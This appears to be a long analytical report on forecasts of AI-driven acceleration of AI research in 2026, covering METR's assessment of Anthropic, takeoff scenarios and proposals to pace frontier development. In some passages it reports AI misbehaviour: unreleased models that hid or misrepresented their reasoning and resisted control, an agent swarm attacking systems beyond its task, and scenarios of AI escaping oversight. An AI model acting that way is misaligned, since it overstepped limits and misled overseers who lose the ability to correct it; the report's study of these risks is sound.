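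METR's assessment of Anthropic came out three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* had placed that speed-up five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They said the model had been wrong and that they hadn't established why.

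They then tried several other ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They now defined this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

| What they extrapolated | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
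| Growth in the uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates are close together, but the methods rely on overlapping evidence from one company, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The last row uses only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, discarding the other simulations doesn't correct the error. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

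All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If researchers already get ten days of work done in each calendar day, they will build a better AI sooner. That AI will speed up their work further, so the next one should arrive sooner still.

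Compounding can greatly increase how much AI advances in a single year. Suppose AI now progresses at twice its old pace. If the pace stays there, the next year brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles every six months, the year brings a little over four years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, about 11. Even 11 years' worth might not be enough to get from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. In *AI 2027*, that step took 23 years of human work, although that figure counts only progress in software.

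Cotra takes the extrapolation seriously partly because METR judges that AI is now the main cause of the faster pace, and because her estimate of uplift roughly matches the staff's own. She also cites Anthropic's filing to sell shares, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

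She also gives reasons for caution. She calls her estimate of uplift very uncertain, and she hadn't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed. Because ideas get harder to find, uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace. For the extrapolation to hold, uplift must grow even faster, and a year in which progress doubled doesn't show whether it will. The rise in Anthropic staff's own estimates between March and November suggests that the feedback loop is much too weak to sustain itself.

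### Other forecasts from November 2026

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar warning on 16 November in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies took no precautions that would slow them significantly. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, was later head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen. He is better placed than most people to judge, but his one in three figure is still a personal estimate.

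Others who followed the same events expect slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Although Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, he still sees a substantial chance of an explosion within about two years.

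### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several recent forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration was only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would account for a speed-up of 1.24 times, and Greenblatt would have been right. The forecasts for mathematics missed by more, with less room for dispute. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and AI helped to solve two.

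Other predictions were too early. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule, and argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any worry about AI. As recently as August, the AI Futures Project judged that AI progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

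Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates years later, and in November 2026 it moved them much earlier. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is sensible, but changes this large suggest that the earlier forecasts were too confident, and the new ones may be too.

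### How much to trust expert judgement

METR's pilot included only eight experts, and a sample that small can't support precise numbers. Replacing one or two of them could have moved the median a long way, and on some questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

People who consider an intelligence explosion unlikely seldom spend years forecasting one, so most specialists take the possibility seriously. Surveying more specialists wouldn't remove this selection bias. Panels drawn from wider fields avoid it, but include many people who have thought about the question only briefly.

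Forecasters' interests could bias their predictions in either direction. Company staff may gain from making their technology look powerful, while academics may risk their reputations by making dramatic predictions. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in frontier AI development, and short timelines make its case more urgent. Such interests don't make a forecast wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to forecasters who publish their assumptions, as the project does.

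Agreement among the November forecasts is also weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests. Many forecasters changed their minds because of the same METR report, so if AI caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks, their forecasts will share that error.

Nobody has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions. Superforecasters earned their reputations by predicting ordinary world events, and AI researchers know how models work but have never seen one take over their field. Their judgement is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting the outcome. In METR's pilot, AI success on month-long, open-ended research projects would have removed most of the disagreement about a threefold acceleration. In the closest public test, expert reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, but the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which several models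 have since surpassed.

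## How the transition to superhuman AI could unfold

What happens after AI surpasses the best researchers depends mostly on how quickly AI keeps improving and on how much of that improvement people outside the leading companies can see, so we couldn't predict it from the timing alone.

### What counts as fast

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments have time to pass laws, see how they work and amend them. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and might be over before most people knew it had begun. The 13 months in *AI 2027* would be a moderate takeoff by this definition.

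Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. If successive doublings took 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, Christiano would call the takeoff slow because the four-year doubling comes first, even though the last three doublings take only seven years in total. Bostrom would call a seven-year transition moderate. Takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition if the economy grew by 3% a year until AI doubled it within a single year.

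The test is precise, but it measures AI's effects rather than its abilities, and we could apply it only afterwards. If AI became vastly superhuman inside a data centre but other organisations took decades to use it, output might never double within four years or within one year, and the test would have no result.

Progress can be fast without being sudden. It is sudden if it departs abruptly from its earlier trend. An AI whose capability doubles every month improves very fast, but someone with monthly data could predict each doubling. Progress can also be smooth inside a company but sudden for everyone else, if the company builds five generations of models and releases only the last.

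When AI matches the best human researchers is a separate question from how quickly it then surpasses them. It could match them in 2027 and take ten years to go far beyond them, or match them in 2045 and take a month. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff would make AI's effects arrive sooner, because weaker systems would be transforming the economy before the strongest ones existed.

### Research speeds up a few times and levels off

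Suppose AI makes AI research three times as fast and the pace then stays there, perhaps because companies can't get enough chips for experiments. Progress that would have taken a decade would instead take three years and four months. Outsiders would see benchmark scores start rising faster and then keep rising at the new rate. Forecasters could work out the new pace within a year or two and plan for it.

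People would have time to correct most mistakes, but less than they are used to. If developers need four months to find and fix a dangerous fault, AI would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year. A law that takes three years to write and pass would apply to models that are ahead of the ones that prompted it by nine years of progress at the old pace. Power would probably stay with several companies and the governments that regulate them, since rivals would get a similar speed-up before the leader was far ahead.

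Anthropic's evidence shows little sign of levelling off so far. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't easily judge this part of METR's assessment because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

### Years of progress in months, inside one company

Suppose the loop runs at ten times the old pace inside a single company, which keeps each new model in-house and uses it to build the next one. In six months the company makes five years' worth of progress. Outsiders might see almost nothing until it released a model, which would seem to have come years too early. Indirect signs might include the company moving chips from paying customers to research, no longer hiring researchers, or announcing discoveries that its public models couldn't have made. Each of these could also have an ordinary explanation.

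People would have little time to correct errors. During a two-week safety test, AI would advance as much as it once did in 20 weeks, so managers would be tempted to shorten the test or hand it to an AI. If a model with a hidden fault helped build its successor, the fault could pass through several generations before anyone noticed.

Power would lie with the few people who decided what the internal models worked on, or with the models themselves if those people could no longer follow the research. A government could still shut down a data centre, but only if officials knew they had a reason to.

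### Leaps where computers can check the answers

AI could also become vastly superhuman at mathematics, programming and finding security flaws while improving slowly at work where success is hard to define. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. If the gap kept widening, startling proofs and a great many software patches would appear in the same year as ordinary economic growth. Outsiders would disagree, with good evidence on both sides, about whether anything important was happening.

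The time available to correct errors would vary by field. A hospital could spend years deciding how to use AI and learn from other hospitals' mistakes. People who maintain software might have only days, because an attacker can use a new flaw as soon as an AI finds it. Companies with the best models would have great power over anyone who relied on software. But they would still need laboratories, factories and regulatory approval to turn their discoveries into medicines or products.

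Like any narrow acceleration, this one might not last, because AI could discover learning methods that let the slower fields catch up.

### What happens to a lead

A small lead can become much larger when progress speeds up. Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leading company starts progressing ten times as fast. The table shows the gap between them in years of progress at the old pace.

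| Months since the leader sped up | Gap if the rival speeds up six months later | Gap if the rival never speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 2.75 years | 2.75 years |
| 6 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 12 | 5 years | 9.5 years |
| 24 | 5 years | 18.5 years |

In the middle column, the rival reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. From the sixth month on, that delay equals five years of progress at the old pace. For comparison, a rival five years behind at the end of 2026 would have the AI of late 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

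However, the speed-up gives the leader no extra time for caution. If it stops for six months to make its models safer, the rival catches up, just as it would have before. A company could therefore have a huge advantage and still believe that it couldn't pause without losing its lead.

The gap could close in other ways. If the leader's progress levels off, the rival reaches the same level six months later. A rival could also steal the leader's model, and would have much more reason to try if it expected to fall years behind. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

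### The dangers and benefits of speed

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, partly because it would probably speed up the causes of risk more than the work of reducing it. AI would improve faster than safety researchers could study it, companies could discuss what to do, or society could respond. A single AI with unintended goals could deliberately corrupt every later one. Larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power. A wider gap between the leader and its rivals would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

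The point about safety research is the least certain, because AI could do safety research too. If AI sped it up as much as capability research, the balance between the two wouldn't change. But safety research would probably speed up less, because a computer can score many improvements in capability, while deciding whether a model is safe often takes human judgement. Elections and court cases would hardly speed up at all.

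GovAI expects an intelligence explosion to bring breakthroughs in science and industry much earlier. The same speed could bring AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and widespread job losses before society had adapted. People might have little or no oversight of automated research, so superintelligent systems could permanently escape human control. Whoever held a decisive lead could also avoid the usual checks on companies and governments. Some people at the AI companies share these worries. Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the GovAI paper with many others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

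The benefits of advanced AI are a real argument against slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Delay would mean that other people die in the same way, so a slowdown has to reduce the danger enough to justify those deaths.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two to study AI's dangers could help. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak to show how dangerous AI would behave. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can learn much more from them. How much a delay would help depends on how well researchers use it, and a year or two might not be enough.

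### How much institutions would slow things down

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Even if AI designed a promising drug in a day, clinical trials would still take years. They then ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by accepting more tests done on computers. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who want to keep existing institutions unchanged.

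Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected the common tendency to treat it like a separate species.

Their argument is convincing for fields like medicine, where discoveries need approval before anyone can use them, but weaker for uses of AI that need no approval. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers long before the hospital has approved any AI of its own, and an AI company can use a new model for research as soon as training ends. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of a fast takeoff more than the dangers.

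Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They want to make society more resilient to harm from AI, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. It would help against attacks by people who use AI, but perhaps less against an AI far beyond human ability. The main disagreement is whether such an AI could get around slow institutions, for instance by persuading the people who run them, and nobody has direct evidence about that yet.

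### Models the public doesn't have

A takeoff inside one company would be hard to spot partly because companies' internal models are already well ahead of their public ones. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills about models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some want training to stop.

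Outsiders can't check these accounts, and the article doesn't measure the gap. But there is public evidence that the gap exists, since Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from misusing it, but it doesn't slow the improvement loop, because the company can still use the model for AI research. It might speed the loop up if chips that would have served customers went to research instead. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

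The public's picture of what AI can do would also become increasingly outdated. If public models are six months behind internal ones, that gap equals a year of progress at the old pace when AI improves twice as fast, and five years when it improves ten times as fast.

### Thresholds for acceleration

Anthropic tries to define in advance how much acceleration would be a warning sign by setting a threshold of doubled progress. According to Cotra, the version of the company's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 adds a requirement that the acceleration plausibly be caused by AI's own research work rather than by faster growth in compute or other inputs.

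This kind of threshold can give a warning long before AI does all the research. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the danger of a large acceleration before full automation. It also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

Anthropic and METR later disagreed about whether the company had crossed the early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic held that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

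If two well-informed teams can't agree, the threshold is hard to use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Delay is another problem. If a company needs six months of scores to be sure that its pace has doubled, and the pace keeps doubling every three months, it will be eight times the old pace by the time the company is sure.

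Anthropic has a motive to stay below the threshold, which is a reason to let outside evaluators judge whether it has, but readers then have to trust conclusions based on evidence they can't see.

### Reporting the pace

Regular reports from every leading company would make such judgements easier. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, which would show whether the loop was getting shorter even if benchmark scores were no longer informative. GovAI proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

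Generation time alone would be a poor measure of speed, because one round might bring ten times the gain of another, and companies could exploit any vagueness about what counts as a round. Detailed reports could also help rivals catch up, which was Anthropic's stated reason for removing so much from METR's assessment. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, but other researchers couldn't check them.

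### Limiting the pace

According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

Amodei supports pacing because of the recent acceleration and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He still opposes a complete halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that stopping would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that AI can be built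 safely.

That essay proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has begun with its own limit. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many rounds of improvement would fit into a year if the company did nothing else during the wait.

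| Length of a round without a wait | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A fixed wait would greatly slow a fast loop but hardly affect a slow one. It also sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth in finite time. But it doesn't limit how much models can improve in each round, and the previous model can continue the research during the wait, so the company would lose only the extra work the new model could have done in those two weeks. A law would also have to define "new frontier model", or a company could avoid the wait by calling each new model an update.

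Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. If rivals carry on as before, the delay shortens Anthropic's lead by the same amount, so a company acting alone can't keep delaying for long without falling behind.

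In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei first called for pacing, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit the leader. This is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set and enforce the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

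Others doubted that there was anything to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, published in June 2026, the computer scientist Mark Riedl accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". METR's assessment, which came months later, makes that complaint harder to sustain. An essay on the blog Noahpinion accepts that the danger is uncertain and recommends preparing now to pace AI development, with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

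Pachocki proposes limits based partly on perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then agree on the next level.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments than OpenAI's do. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 76, the average loss per fragment is 0.76 over 100 fragments but 0.63 over 120. Anthropic would therefore seem closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct for, and they are right, since developers could compare the loss per character instead.

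Other objections are harder to answer. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could deliberately make a model worse at predicting text with almost no loss of the abilities that matter. A limit on pretraining would also leave developers free to improve models through reinforcement learning. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, so he would rather cap compute. If the limit ended suddenly, because developers had reached the milestone or a rival had stolen the algorithms, developers could apply several years of accumulated progress in a single training run.
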